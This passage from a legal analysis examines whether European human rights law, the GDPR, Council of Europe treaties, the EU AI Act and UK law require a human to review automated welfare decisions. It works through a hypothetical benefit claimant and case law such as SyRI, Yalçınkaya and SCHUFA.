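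Ms A would do better to rely on *Tsfayo v. the United Kingdom* (2006), which the Court distinguished in *Ali*. The dispute in *Tsfayo* was about whether the claimant had a good excuse for claiming housing benefit late. Councillors sat on the board that reviewed the refusal, although the council had to pay half of any backdated award. The Court found a violation because the board's findings decided the matter and no independent court could properly re-examine them. Whether Ms A lives with a partner is a similar question. Answering it may require some judgment about what counts as living together, but it requires no expert knowledge of housing policy, and her entitlement to a sum of money depends on the answer. Review by a court that could ask only whether the city had acted irrationally would probably not be enough.

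The *Ali* judgment arose from a UK case, but two years later, in *Poshteh*, the UK Supreme Court declined to accept that help with housing was a civil right until a Grand Chamber had considered the question (Daly, *Form and Substance in Article 6 ECHR*). That disagreement concerns benefits in kind, such as accommodation, rather than payments like Ms A's.

Courts must review a decision more closely when it punishes someone. In *Ramos Nunes de Carvalho e Sá v. Portugal* (2018), decided by the European Court of Human Rights, a judge had challenged disciplinary decisions before Portugal's Supreme Court, which held no public hearing and conducted only a limited review. The Grand Chamber found a violation. It distinguished disciplinary penalties from ordinary administrative discretion and held that the facts matter as much as the law in disciplinary cases. If the city accused Ms A of fraud and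 penalized her in addition to stopping her benefit, she could argue by analogy that a court must examine the evidence closely.

The case law allows restrained review in specialised fields, usually because someone with professional knowledge has exercised judgment. An authority might argue that judges should also defer to risk scores because they are technical, but if nobody exercised such judgment, much of the reason for restraint disappears. Even in technical cases, the Court expects judges to deal with the evidence. In *Chaudet v. France* (2009), it accepted the Conseil d'État's review of a medical decision about fitness to fly because the judges had addressed all the applicant's arguments and assessed the whole medical file.

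*Chevrol v. France* (2003) reached the opposite result. The Conseil d'État had treated as binding a minister's opinion on whether a treaty applied, and the applicant could not challenge that opinion. The Court held that the Conseil d'État had not exercised full jurisdiction. A judge who accepted the city's score without being able to examine how the system produced it would be in a similar position, although the score comes from a program rather than a minister. Article 6 may help Ms A most by preventing the court from simply adopting the first decision. It gives her little control over who makes that decision.

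### Does a tribunal have to consist of humans?

All of this assumes that a human sits on the tribunal. Nobody doubted that when states drafted the Convention, and the Court has taken it for granted. In *Guðmundur Andri Ástráðsson v. Iceland* (2020), about the irregular appointment of an appeal judge, the Grand Chamber held that the very notion of a tribunal implies judges selected on merit, with technical competence and "moral integrity". One can test a program's competence, but it is difficult to see what moral integrity would mean for it. The case law on terms of office and on protecting members from outside pressure also presupposes people.

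On the other side, someone could argue that a program should qualify as a tribunal if it offers guarantees equivalent to those of bodies the Court has already accepted. The Court looks at the guarantees a body offers, whatever its name in national law and even if it is outside the ordinary courts. On this basis, it has accepted a forestry disputes committee, a criminal damage compensation board and sports arbitrators.

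That argument seems weak at present. The bodies the Court accepted were unusual in their composition or powers, but they had members who could hear a party and answer for their decision. Still, *Ástráðsson* concerned whether humans had been lawfully appointed, so the judgment is strong evidence of what "tribunal" means but not a ruling on machines. It also doesn't apply to officials who decide before a case reaches court, so a state could fully accept the judgment and still run its welfare office without people.

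### Article 8 and the Dutch fraud-detection system

Article 8 applies earlier in the process. An authority that interferes with private life or the home must have a legal basis, pursue a legitimate aim and keep the interference proportionate. The legal basis must be accessible and foreseeable and protect people against arbitrary use of power. The Court has also derived procedural requirements from Article 8. In *W. v. the United Kingdom* (1987), about a local authority's decisions on a father's contact with his child, it required the authority to involve parents enough to protect their interests. In *McCann v. the United Kingdom* (2008), it held that anyone at risk of losing a home should in principle be able to have an independent tribunal decide whether the loss is proportionate.

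These rules fall just short of a right to human review. The authority in *W.* had to know the father's views and take them into account, which only people could do in 1987. The tribunal's review in *McCann* could come after the decision. Stopping a benefit also differs from ordering an eviction, so Ms A would have to show how losing the rent money threatened her home.

A Dutch court applied Article 8 directly to a welfare algorithm in February 2020. SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*) was a legal and technical system for detecting fraud involving benefits, taxes and employment rules. Municipalities, the tax authority, benefit agencies and inspectorates could ask the social affairs minister to approve a joint project in which they pooled their files, often to investigate a particular neighbourhood. The legislation permitted seventeen categories of data, including work, fines, taxes, property,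 education, debts, benefits and health insurance.

A separate body replaced names with codes, linked the files and ran them through a risk model. It then restored the identities behind the hits and sent the hits to analysts at the labour inspectorate, who examined them again and made a final selection. The participating authorities could then receive a risk report, which meant that a person was worth investigating. The report did not itself stop a benefit or impose a fine, and the people concerned were not automatically told about it.

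Civil rights organisations sued the Dutch state, and a trade union federation joined them. The District Court of The Hague accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology for it. But it held that a risk report had a significant effect on a person's private life, even without direct legal consequences. The court asked whether the legislation struck a fair balance between the benefits of SyRI and the intrusion into private life, citing the statement in *S. and Marper* that states pioneering new technologies bear a special responsibility.

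The main problem was that the state would not disclose the risk model or the indicators, arguing that people could then adjust their behaviour to avoid detection. The claimants believed the system used self-learning methods, the state said it only compared data according to fixed indicators, and the court could not verify either account. The court noted that the legislation allowed more advanced techniques, and that people could not understand how a report about them had arisen or properly defend themselves against it. Because authorities used SyRI in poorer neighbourhoods, there was also a risk of discrimination that outsiders could not check.

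The court also found that the SyRI legislation set too few limits on the quantity of data and that no independent body assessed each project in full before the minister approved it. It held that the legislation violated Article 8 and had no binding effect. The government did not appeal.

The court did not establish a right to human review or hold that a person must examine every hit, although campaigners sometimes treat the judgment as support for such a right. It left open whether a risk report was an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, and whether any of that article's exceptions applied, because it could decide the case under the Convention without answering those questions. The design already included human analysts, but their presence could not make up for a model that neither the people affected nor the judges could inspect, and the legislation failed.

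The judgment also does not prohibit risk profiling, and as a first-instance ruling in one country it does not bind the Strasbourg Court. Ms A could use it to argue that the law must let her find out why the system classified her as having a partner, and that an official's confirmation is no substitute for this disclosure.

### An effective remedy, and the trouble with automatic inference

Article 13 fills some of the gaps that Article 6 leaves. It applies whenever someone has an arguable claim that an authority has violated another Convention right, so it can cover an immigration decision that separates a family. The "national authority" that provides the remedy need not be a court, but its powers and independence still matter, and it must be able to deal with the substance of the complaint and grant relief.

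In *De Souza Ribeiro v. France* (2012), a Brazilian man who had grown up in French Guiana asked a court to halt his removal. The authorities put him on a plane less than an hour later, before a judge had looked at the case. The Grand Chamber found a violation of Article 13 together with Article 8, because such haste made the remedy useless in practice. Automated decisions can cause the same problem by taking effect before anyone can challenge them. But restoring a benefit is easier than reversing a removal, so Ms A would have a weaker case for review before the decision takes effect unless she faced eviction.

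The complaint procedure could also be automated. If the city answered Ms A by running the same program on the same data, she would receive the same result, which would not be a remedy. Article 13 therefore supports a check that is independent of the first system and able to consider new evidence. A person is the obvious candidate, but the argument concerns independence, so any other check that was really independent would also satisfy it.

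The Court's strongest objection to mechanical reasoning from digital data comes from a criminal case, *Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023). After the attempted coup of July 2016, Turkish courts convicted large numbers of people of belonging to the movement that the government blamed for it. The decisive evidence against the applicant, a former teacher, was that he had used ByLock, an encrypted messaging app that the Turkish courts believed only members of the movement used.

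The offence of membership required knowledge and intent. The Grand Chamber held that the Turkish courts had in effect presumed both from the use of ByLock, an unforeseeably broad reading of the law. *Interview with Mr Hakan Kaplankaya on the importance of the ECtHR judgement*, published by the advocacy group Broken Chalk, describes the result as an "almost automatic presumption". Using ByLock might indicate some connection with the movement, but it did not prove complete submission to its hierarchy. The Grand Chamber found, by eleven votes to six, a violation of Article 7, which prohibits punishment without law.

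The European Court of Human Rights also found a violation of Article 6, because the defence had not received the raw ByLock data and the Turkish courts had not properly answered its requests for an independent examination or its doubts about the data's reliability. The majority on this point was much larger, at sixteen votes to one (European Court of Human Rights, *Türkiye must address systemic problem of convictions for terrorism offences*, 2023). About 8,500 similar applications were pending, and the Court told Türkiye to correct the problem generally and not only in this case (European Court of Human Rights, *Judgment concerning Türkiye*, 2023).

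The city infers from data that Ms A has a partner, much as the Turkish courts inferred membership from the use of an application. But Article 7 applies only to criminal punishment, and a benefit decision does not require proof of intent. Ms A can therefore rely only on the reasoning about evidence, which requires that a person be able to contest digital data effectively when a decision rests on it. Lists of an application's users have also had administrative consequences. The teacher in *İ.Ç. v. Türkiye* (2026), which appears in the European Court of Human Rights' *Article 6 Civil* list of new cases, lost a job after being listed as a user of a messaging service.

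*Yalçınkaya* is awkward for supporters of human review because human judges reached the convictions. The judges had legal training, heard the accused and could have acquitted, yet they treated one data point as decisive. If a human who reasons this way violates the Convention, then putting a human in the city's benefit office does not by itself prevent a violation. The judgment also cannot show that the Convention bars machines from deciding, because the fault it found was not that a machine had decided.

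### The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights

The 1966 UN Covenant is worded somewhat differently but leads to much the same result. Article 14 guarantees a fair hearing by a competent, independent and impartial tribunal in criminal cases and in a "suit at law". The UN Human Rights Committee, in its General Comment No. 32 (2007), interprets "suit at law" according to the nature of the right at stake, including disputes over social security benefits but excluding expulsion proceedings. A claimant in Ms A's position would therefore be entitled to a tribunal but, as in Strasbourg, would have no express right to a human official before that stage.

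Article 13 of the Covenant deals specifically with expulsion. Its wording on review by the authority or designated persons closely resembles that of Protocol No. 7, and it too applies only to foreigners who are lawfully in the country.

Article 17 prohibits arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy, family and home. In General Comment No. 16 (1988), the Committee already discussed computers and data banks, and wrote that people should be able to find out which authorities hold data about them and have incorrect data corrected. A more promising basis for a right to human review is the Committee's statement that the designated authority must decide on each interference "on a case-by-case basis".

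A lawyer could use this phrase against a system like SyRI, in which authorities linked the files of whole neighbourhoods before they suspected anyone in particular. It is less useful against the decision to stop a benefit, because software can process cases one at a time and consider more details of each than an official would. To conclude that individual decisions must be made by humans, a court would need to add the premise that assessing a case properly requires human judgment. The comment does not include that premise, and it is not binding on states.

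### Should a human decision be a right in itself?

If existing guarantees leave this gap, one response is to recognise a new right. Shany argues in *From digital rights to international human rights* (2023) that a right to a human decision is already emerging. He traces it to a 1978 French law that restricted reliance on automated profiling in certain decisions about human conduct. The EU took up the idea in 1995 and again in the GDPR. Similar provisions exist in Chinese law, in the consumer laws of some American states, in the Council of Europe's modernised data protection convention, and in an African Union convention that entered into force in June 2023.

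Shany argues that a widespread legal rule can become a human right only if the right belongs to everyone, people cannot lose it through their status or conduct, and states have duties to protect it. He also finds that lawmakers have usually justified new human rights by making a moral case, analysing a problem that the right would address, and pointing to broad political support. The moral case for a right to a human decision includes concerns about arbitrariness, lack of accountability, discrimination, exclusion from the process, and the indignity of being judged through a "data shadow" by something without empathy. The problem is the speed and uncertain effects of AI. Political support was the weakest element when he wrote, although he expected it to grow.

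This is a good account of how a new right could gain recognition, but it only partly answers whether it should. Shany, in the abstract of *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision* (2023), calls his criteria "mostly descriptive". The spread of legislation may show that states regard human decisions as fundamental, or that they thought human rights treaties did not cover the matter and so passed ordinary laws. Some of these laws prohibit automated decisions, while others let people opt out or merely provide an appeal. Many contain exceptions based on consent, contract or statute, which are hard to reconcile with a right that people are supposed to hold in all circumstances.

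Shany himself regards this as a new right. In his later work on interpretation, he adds a practical objection to deriving it from the right to privacy, which already covers police searches, reputation, reproductive choices, air pollution and forced evictions. He calls a guarantee this overloaded a "mega-human right" and worries that it no longer gives clear guidance. Adding human decisions would bring in yet another purpose. He also notes that the Court of Justice decided a case about credit scores without mentioning fundamental rights, although the Advocate General advising it had linked the GDPR's rule on automated decisions to those rights.

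European soft law, meaning non-binding statements by international bodies, has tended to recommend safeguards less specific than human review. The background paper on AI by the European Court of Human Rights' Registry lists a 2020 resolution on policing and criminal justice in which the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly called for judicial review and for human responsibility for decisions, including liability and remedies. In a 2023 recommendation, the Council's Commissioner for Human Rights called for independent oversight and effective remedies. A state could follow both documents without having an official examine each case.

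In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the American legal scholar Aziz Huq rejects a general right to a human decision. He finds that none of four possible justifications supports such a right: accuracy across the population, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the quality of the state's reasoning about the individual, and harmful effects on others. He argues that machines are sometimes more accurate than people, and that people can be opaque, careless or prejudiced. He thinks limits on automation should depend on what predictive tools can and cannot do. Where these tools are suitable, he would usually address concerns about due process, privacy and discrimination through a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision".

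Huq's comparison is fairer than one between a flawed machine and an ideal official. It also agrees with most of the case law, where the Court has looked for a proper inquiry, adequate reasons and a real chance to contest the result. But calibration in its statistical sense is a property of groups. Suppose the city's system gives 100 claimants an 80 percent probability of having an undeclared partner. If it is well calibrated, about 80 of them have one. Ms A may be among the other 20, and she cannot use the system's good record to show it. Huq's wider standard would have to include a procedure for hearing her, which would bring it closer to what many supporters of human review want.

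Huq and Shany would probably agree about a system that cannot take in anything Ms A tells it. They disagree about an agent that could write to her, check her explanation against new evidence, correct its own mistake and explain its reasons accurately. On Huq's view, she would have no general claim to an official. On Shany's, the dignity of a person whose important interests are at stake would still weigh in favour of human review. Courts have not yet turned that concern into a requirement under Articles 6, 8 or 13, so for now Ms A can insist on a human much more confidently once her case reaches a judge than while the city is still handling it.

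## What do the rules that mention human involvement say?

Legislators began regulating automated decisions in 1978, long before a human rights court had to consider one. Some of their rules give rights directly to people like Ms A, while others could help her indirectly as evidence of European consensus. Her lawyer has to start with the wording of these rules, which varies more than the common phrase "human oversight" suggests.

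### From "seul fondement" to "solely"

France passed its data protection act in January 1978, four years after the newspaper *Le Monde* revealed SAFARI, a government plan to link files on citizens through a single identification number. Under Article 2, a court could not base a decision that assessed human behaviour even partly on an automated profile. An administrative authority or a company could use a profile for such a decision, but not as the only basis ("seul fondement"). Article 3 entitled people to know and dispute the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

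The act did not require a human to supply the rest of the basis for a decision. Read literally, it would have allowed a benefit office to combine a profile with a second file without an official considering either.

In 1995 the EU's Data Protection Directive (95/46) extended a similar rule to every member state. Article 15 covered decisions that had legal or significant effects and rested solely on automated processing "intended to evaluate certain personal aspects", such as creditworthiness or conduct. A contract or statute could override this rule, usually only if the person had some protection, such as a chance to give her point of view. The directive did not mention a human reviewer.

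An advocate who wants to read "solely" broadly can cite the rule's drafting history. In a 1992 explanatory memorandum, the European Commission, which proposes EU legislation, warned that a machine's result can look so objective that a human decision-maker gives it too much weight and abdicates responsibility, a problem known as automation bias. If the drafters feared that officials would defer to software, they probably didn't want such an official's signature to exempt a decision from the rule. But they wrote "solely" when they could have written "mainly".

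The GDPR replaced the directive in May 2018 and applies directly, without national legislation. Article 22 dropped the requirement that the processing evaluate personal aspects. A simple program that compares Ms A's rent with her income therefore falls more clearly under the GDPR than it did under the directive. However, recital 71, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, still refers to evaluating personal aspects. Article 22 also added explicit consent to the exceptions and was the first of these rules to mention human intervention.

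### Article 22 of the GDPR, phrase by phrase

Article 22 of the GDPR gives a person the right "not to be subject to" a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal effects for her or "similarly significantly affects" her. Stopping housing benefit has a legal effect, so Ms A meets that condition. The GDPR protects only natural persons, so a company that loses a building permit because of a program's decision has to rely on administrative law instead.

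The phrase "right not to be subject to" may prohibit the city from automating the decision unless an exception applies, or it may give Ms A a right that she has to invoke, so that the automated decision stands until she objects. A right that has to be invoked would do little for claimants who do not know that software decided their case. The Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note on reforming the article, includes both readings in one sentence, which praises a draft for preserving both "the structure of the prohibition" and the provision's "rights-based nature".

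Whether Ms A has a case under Article 22 depends on how "solely" is read, because an official confirmed the decision to stop her benefit. On a literal reading, any human step takes a decision outside the article. If the word is read in light of its purpose, the article still covers a decision when the human step could not have changed it. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) defines automated decision-making as a decision taken "without meaningful human involvement", as many lawyers would. But that wording comes from regulators and commentators. The GDPR itself uses "meaningful" to describe the information that people should receive about the logic of an automated decision, not the human involvement in it.

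The purposive reading allows the meaning to develop. In *CILFIT* (1982), the Court of Justice held that judges should interpret EU law in light of how it has evolved by the time they apply it. Suppose that the city's officials rejected one in ten of the system's proposals in 2018 and now reject one in ten thousand. Although the word has not changed, a court might reasonably find that software alone now determines the decisions. But it might also find that officials reject fewer proposals because the system has improved, so the rejection rate cannot settle the question by itself.

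If a decision is solely automated, the city needs one of three exceptions. The first, for decisions necessary for a contract, rarely applies to benefit offices. The second is explicit consent, which the city could not easily rely on because another recital says people are unlikely to consent freely where there is a clear imbalance of power, particularly with a public authority. The third covers decisions that EU or national law authorises, provided that the law also lays down "suitable measures" to safeguard the person. Recital 71 adds that the authorisation should be express, and gives the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion as an example. A general statutory duty to check who is entitled to benefits would probably not be enough.

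Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives a person at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express her point of view and to contest the decision, but only when the decision is based on a contract or on consent. For decisions that a law authorises, Article 22 requires suitable measures but does not list them. The GDPR therefore expressly guarantees human intervention to someone whose bank refuses a loan, but not to someone whose city stops her benefit under a statute.

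Courts could read a right to human intervention into the GDPR's exception for automated decisions authorised by law. Recital 71 lists human intervention among the safeguards that should apply "in any case", and it is hard to see why claimants should have less protection against the state than against a bank. The strongest argument against this reading is that the EU adopted a directive on data processing by police and prosecutors on the same day as the GDPR, and that directive requires any law authorising solely automated decisions to provide at least a right to human intervention. The legislators therefore knew how to write the guarantee for public authorities, but they left it out of the GDPR's exception. A recital can help a judge interpret an article, but it cannot add an obligation that the article lacks.

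National legislatures have used this freedom differently. France, for example, decided in 2018 that authorities may fully automate many first decisions but may not let software alone answer an administrative appeal.

The words "human intervention on the part of the controller" also leave much unspecified. The controller is whoever decides why and how to process the data, here the city, so the person who intervenes may work alongside the people who run the system. The article does not require her to be senior to anyone or uninvolved in the first decision, as the review officer in *Ali* had to be. It does not specify her powers either, but the context suggests she must be able to change the decision, since the right to contest it would otherwise mean little. The intervention comes after the decision, because the exceptions allow software to decide first.

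Article 22(4) adds a stricter rule for sensitive data, such as data about health, ethnic origin, sex life or sexual orientation. Software may not base a decision on such data without suitable safeguards and either explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest. An inference that Ms A shares her home with a partner comes close to data about her sex life, so her lawyer should ask what the city's system infers.

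### The attempt to rewrite the article

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify EU rules on data and technology. It would have replaced the right in Article 22 with a permission. Under the draft, a decision with significant effects "may be based solely on automated processing", but only where a contract, a law or explicit consent justified it.

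Although the list of exceptions stayed almost the same, turning them into conditions of a permission would have affected interpretation. Courts usually read exceptions to a right narrowly, and they have less reason to read the conditions of a permission that way. The proposal would also have ended the dispute over whether "solely automated" decisions are forbidden by default, in a way that favours those who automate. For contracts, it added that a solely automated decision could be necessary even if a human could have taken it. It moved the exceptions into paragraph 1 of Article 22, but the guarantee of human intervention still referred to the exceptions in paragraph 2.

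The proposal then went to the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union, where national governments negotiate and adopt EU legislation (the Council of Europe is a separate organisation). The member state chairing the Council's meetings, called the Presidency, circulated a first compromise draft, *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), on 20 February. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, welcomed the draft in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) because the changes to the structure of Article 22 appeared to have been removed. In *The Digital Omnibus*, EDRi called the article one of the GDPR's key safeguards against harmful automated decisions.

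In April the Presidency brought Article 22 back into the negotiations with new wording because, according to its explanatory note, several governments had asked for it. A draft of 21 May, the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), restored the "right not to be subject to" a solely automated decision and kept the familiar exceptions. A recital kept the Commission's point about contracts, that a company may automate a decision even if a human could also take it. The draft also corrected the reference in the guarantee of human intervention, but it again limited the guarantee to contracts and consent, so it would not have changed Ms A's position.

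By June the Presidency seems to have regarded the matter as minor. Its note *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026) listed seventeen simplifications to convince governments that the package was worth having, and none of them concerned Article 22.

The Council announced its negotiating position in *Digital rulebook* (2026) on 21 October. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the position keeps the existing definition of personal data and changes the rules on AI training, cookies and incident reporting. White mentions no change to Article 22. That fits the direction of the spring drafts, but it is weak evidence that the legal text makes no change, because a news report may omit one. Lawyers should check the May wording against the October position before relying on it.

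According to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. The Parliament expects to agree its own position in February 2027, and the institutions can negotiate a final text only after that. Until they adopt one, the 2016 wording of Article 22 remains the law.

When the Commission proposed turning the right into a permission, governments asked for the right back but did not strengthen it. A judge could therefore cite the drafts as some evidence of consensus on the existing rule, but hardly on a broader one.

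### Two Council of Europe treaties

The Council of Europe's first data protection treaty, Convention 108 of 1981, had no rule on automated decisions. A 2018 protocol adds one in the modernised version, known as Convention 108+. Under Article 9, every individual has a right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affects him or her and is based solely on automated processing "without having his or her views taken into consideration". A law may make an exception if it lays down suitable safeguards. People can also ask for the reasoning behind data processing when the results are applied to them.

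Article 9 protects a person's chance to be heard and does not mention a human. According to the protocol's explanatory report, people should be able to show that data are inaccurate or that a profile does not fit their situation. In 2018 this more or less implied a human listener. Today a language model agent could read Ms A's letter, compare her explanation with the file and change the result. A court would then have to decide whether a program can take someone's views "into consideration" or whether only a mind can do so. The drafters probably never considered this question. Evolutive interpretation could reduce the human role if the court accepts that software now does what only people could do before.

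The protocol needs 38 ratifications to enter into force among the states that have accepted it, and in mid-2025 it was still a few short. Even so, the Strasbourg Court could use it as evidence of common ground, as it did with the European Social Charter in *Demir and Baykara*.

The Framework Convention on AI of 2024 requires more of governments in some respects, but it qualifies nearly every requirement. Article 14 covers remedies for human rights violations that result from AI systems. States must ensure that people have enough information to contest decisions that a system made or "substantially informed", and that they can complain to a competent authority. "Substantially informed" is much wider than "solely". It would cover the decision to stop Ms A's benefit even if the official who confirmed it had read the whole file.

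Article 15 requires "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights" where an AI system significantly affects the enjoyment of human rights, but it doesn't list them. For cases in which a system takes or substantially informs a decision, the explanatory report gives the example of human oversight, including human review of the decision before or after it takes effect. This is the clearest statement in any of the Council of Europe's texts that human review belongs among the guarantees. But explanatory reports do not bind states, and this one offers review only as an example. It also treats review before and after the decision takes effect as alternatives.

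Using the Framework Convention to update the 1950 Convention may also be circular. Article 14 requires remedies only "to the extent" that a state's existing international obligations require them, and Article 15 ties its guarantees to applicable international and domestic law. For European states, those obligations come largely from the 1950 Convention, so a judge who consults the new treaty to learn what the old one now requires may be referred back to the old one. She could still use the explanatory report as a sign of what governments considered a normal safeguard in 2024.

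The Council of Europe announced that the European Union ratified the Framework Convention on 15 May 2026. The entry in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, listed 21 signatories in October 2026, of which only the EU had ratified. The treaty was not yet in force then, because five signatories must ratify it first, including three Council of Europe member states. It still needed four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states, since the EU is not one.

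### What the AI Act asks of the people in charge

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers human oversight in the most detail, but only for "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the act lists the uses that count as high-risk. They include public authorities' decisions about who is eligible for essential benefits and services, and whether to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The annex also covers the assessment of asylum, visa and residence applications, admission to schools and universities, several kinds of policing, and tools that help judges research and apply the law.

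The list omits many administrative decisions, including tax assessments, building permits and business licences. According to a recital, tools for the administrative proceedings of tax and customs authorities do not count as law enforcement systems. The list covers the software Ms A's city uses if that software revokes benefits and meets the act's definition of AI. A system that only flags claimants for investigation, as the Danish one does, is harder to classify because flagging someone does not revoke a benefit. A lawyer would argue that such a system still evaluates the claimant's eligibility.

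Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. The provider must supply the system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

They must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do and to monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected results. In Ms A's city, someone should know how often the system wrongly infers a partner, and in what kinds of household. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to defer to software, which the act mentions by name. This is a modest requirement, because an official can know about the tendency and still defer.

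The system must also let its overseers interpret its output correctly. If the screen shows 0.8 next to Ms A's name, the official needs to know whether it means an 80 percent probability that she has a partner or her position in a ranking of claimants. With language models, a court may have to decide whether "correctly interpret" covers only what the text means or also why the model produced it.

The ability most useful to Ms A is the power to decide, "in any particular situation", not to use the system or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Finally, overseers must be able to intervene in the system's operation or halt it with a stop button or similar procedure.

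A provider can satisfy all this even if no official ever overrides the system, because Article 14 requires only that people be able to. Article 26 adds duties for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, which here is the city. The city must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and it must inform people when it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. "Authority" should at least rule out an official whose manager forbids her to disagree with the software. But Article 26 does not require the official who oversees the system to open Ms A's file.

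The act does require a human check in one case. Where a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for policing, migration and border control where it would be disproportionate. A judge might infer from the biometric rule that the legislature deliberately did not require such checks elsewhere. The inference seems sound for Article 14, and it makes it hard to defend an evolutive reading that adds a duty to review every benefit decision.

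Article 86 gives the affected person the right to demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the deployer takes a decision based on a high-risk system's output, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Confirmation by a human does not defeat this right, though it may defeat the right under Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 86 entitles Ms A to an explanation but not to a new decision, although she could use what she learns in an appeal under national law.

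None of this helps her yet, because a 2026 amendment postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, those not built into products such as medical devices, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. National representatives confirmed the compromise on 13 May, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*, and the Council gave its final approval in June, according to EUbusiness's *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). A commentary from the European American Chamber of Commerce in New York (EACCNY) describes the act's basic structure as intact. Article 86 depends on the same high-risk classification, so claimants can hardly rely on it earlier. For systems already in use, the original act gave public authorities until August 2030 to comply.

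### "Meaningful human involvement" in British law

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after Brexit, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK version with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026.

Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one taken with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the definition must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The British statute therefore includes the word "meaningful", which EU regulators had to supply by interpretation. Ms A's lawyer would no longer have to argue that a token confirmation is not enough, only that the confirmation in her case was a token one. But the act does not explain what makes involvement meaningful, and the reference to profiling shows only that an official who relies heavily on a profile should expect more questions.

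The British rules are also more permissive, because authorities and companies no longer need a contract, consent or specific law before they automate a significant decision. Article 22B keeps such restrictions only for decisions based on sensitive data. It also bars full automation when the processing relies on a new legal ground, recognised legitimate interests.

In exchange, Article 22C requires safeguards for every significant decision that is solely automated. The controller must inform the person about the decision and enable her to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards apply even when a statute authorised the decision. In Britain, Ms A would have fewer grounds to object that software decided her case, but a clearer right to have a human look at it afterwards. Before the reform, British law let a person in her position ask within a month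 for a reconsideration or for a new decision that was not solely automated. Article 22C does not promise a new decision as plainly, so the protection it gives will depend heavily on how courts interpret "intervention".

Under Article 22D, a minister can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that specify kinds of cases in which human involvement does or does not count as meaningful. Such regulations would leave British judges less room to develop the term's meaning themselves. They would not bind the Strasbourg Court, which could still find that the resulting procedure violates the 1950 Convention.

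Of these instruments, only the AI Act specifies what the human must be able to do to a result, but it gives Ms A no right to require anyone to do it.

| Instrument and status | Who must act | When | With what power | Words open to evolving meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22; in force | The controller, at the person's request | After a solely automated decision | Unspecified, though the person may contest the decision; no express right to intervention where a law authorises the decision | "solely", "human intervention", "suitable measures" |
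| Convention 108+, Article 9; not in force in mid-2025 | The controller | Before or while deciding | To take the person's views into account; no mention of a human | "solely", "views taken into consideration" |
| Framework Convention on AI, Articles 14 and 15; not in force in October 2026 | The state | Before or after the decision, according to the explanatory report | Unspecified | "substantially informed", "effective procedural guarantees" |
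| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26; from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems | The provider designs the system, and the deployer assigns people to oversee it | While the system is in use | To understand, disregard, override, reverse or stop, with no duty to review each case | "effectively", "appropriate and proportionate", "authority" |
| AI Act, Article 86; usable in practice from the same date | The deployer, at the person's request | After the decision | To explain, with no duty to reconsider | "on the basis of", "clear and meaningful explanations" |
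| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D; in force since February 2026 | The controller | After a solely automated decision | Unspecified, though the person may make representations and contest the decision | "meaningful human involvement", unless a minister defines it; "human intervention" |

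## When do courts and regulators treat human involvement as real?

An official confirmed the decision to stop Ms A's benefit, so the city will probably argue that a human made it. European courts and data protection authorities have assessed several such arguments. Most of their cases involved companies, such as credit agencies and ride-hailing firms, but they applied the GDPR, whose Article 22 on solely automated decisions binds companies and public authorities with the same wording. One judgment, on the screening of air passengers, directly concerned state authorities.

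### Which step is the decision?

A court has to identify the decision before it can ask whether a human took part in it. The Court of Justice did this in *SCHUFA* (2023). SCHUFA is a private German company that calculates scores predicting whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

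Hesse's data protection authority rejected her complaint, and she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court found that banks refused almost every consumer whose score was too low, and it asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score was already an automated decision.

The Court of Justice held that SCHUFA's credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court read "decision" broadly because Article 22 covers acts that significantly affect someone as well as acts with legal effects. On a narrower reading, companies could avoid the article by dividing the work between them. SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation of the score because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not give her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

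The Court did not examine what the bank's employees had done. Everyone agreed that software produced the score, so the decision was "solely" automated at that earlier step. According to a commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023), the harder question was whether a score is a decision at all. On that question, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders behave. A loan officer might therefore read the whole file and still be too late to take the case outside Article 22.

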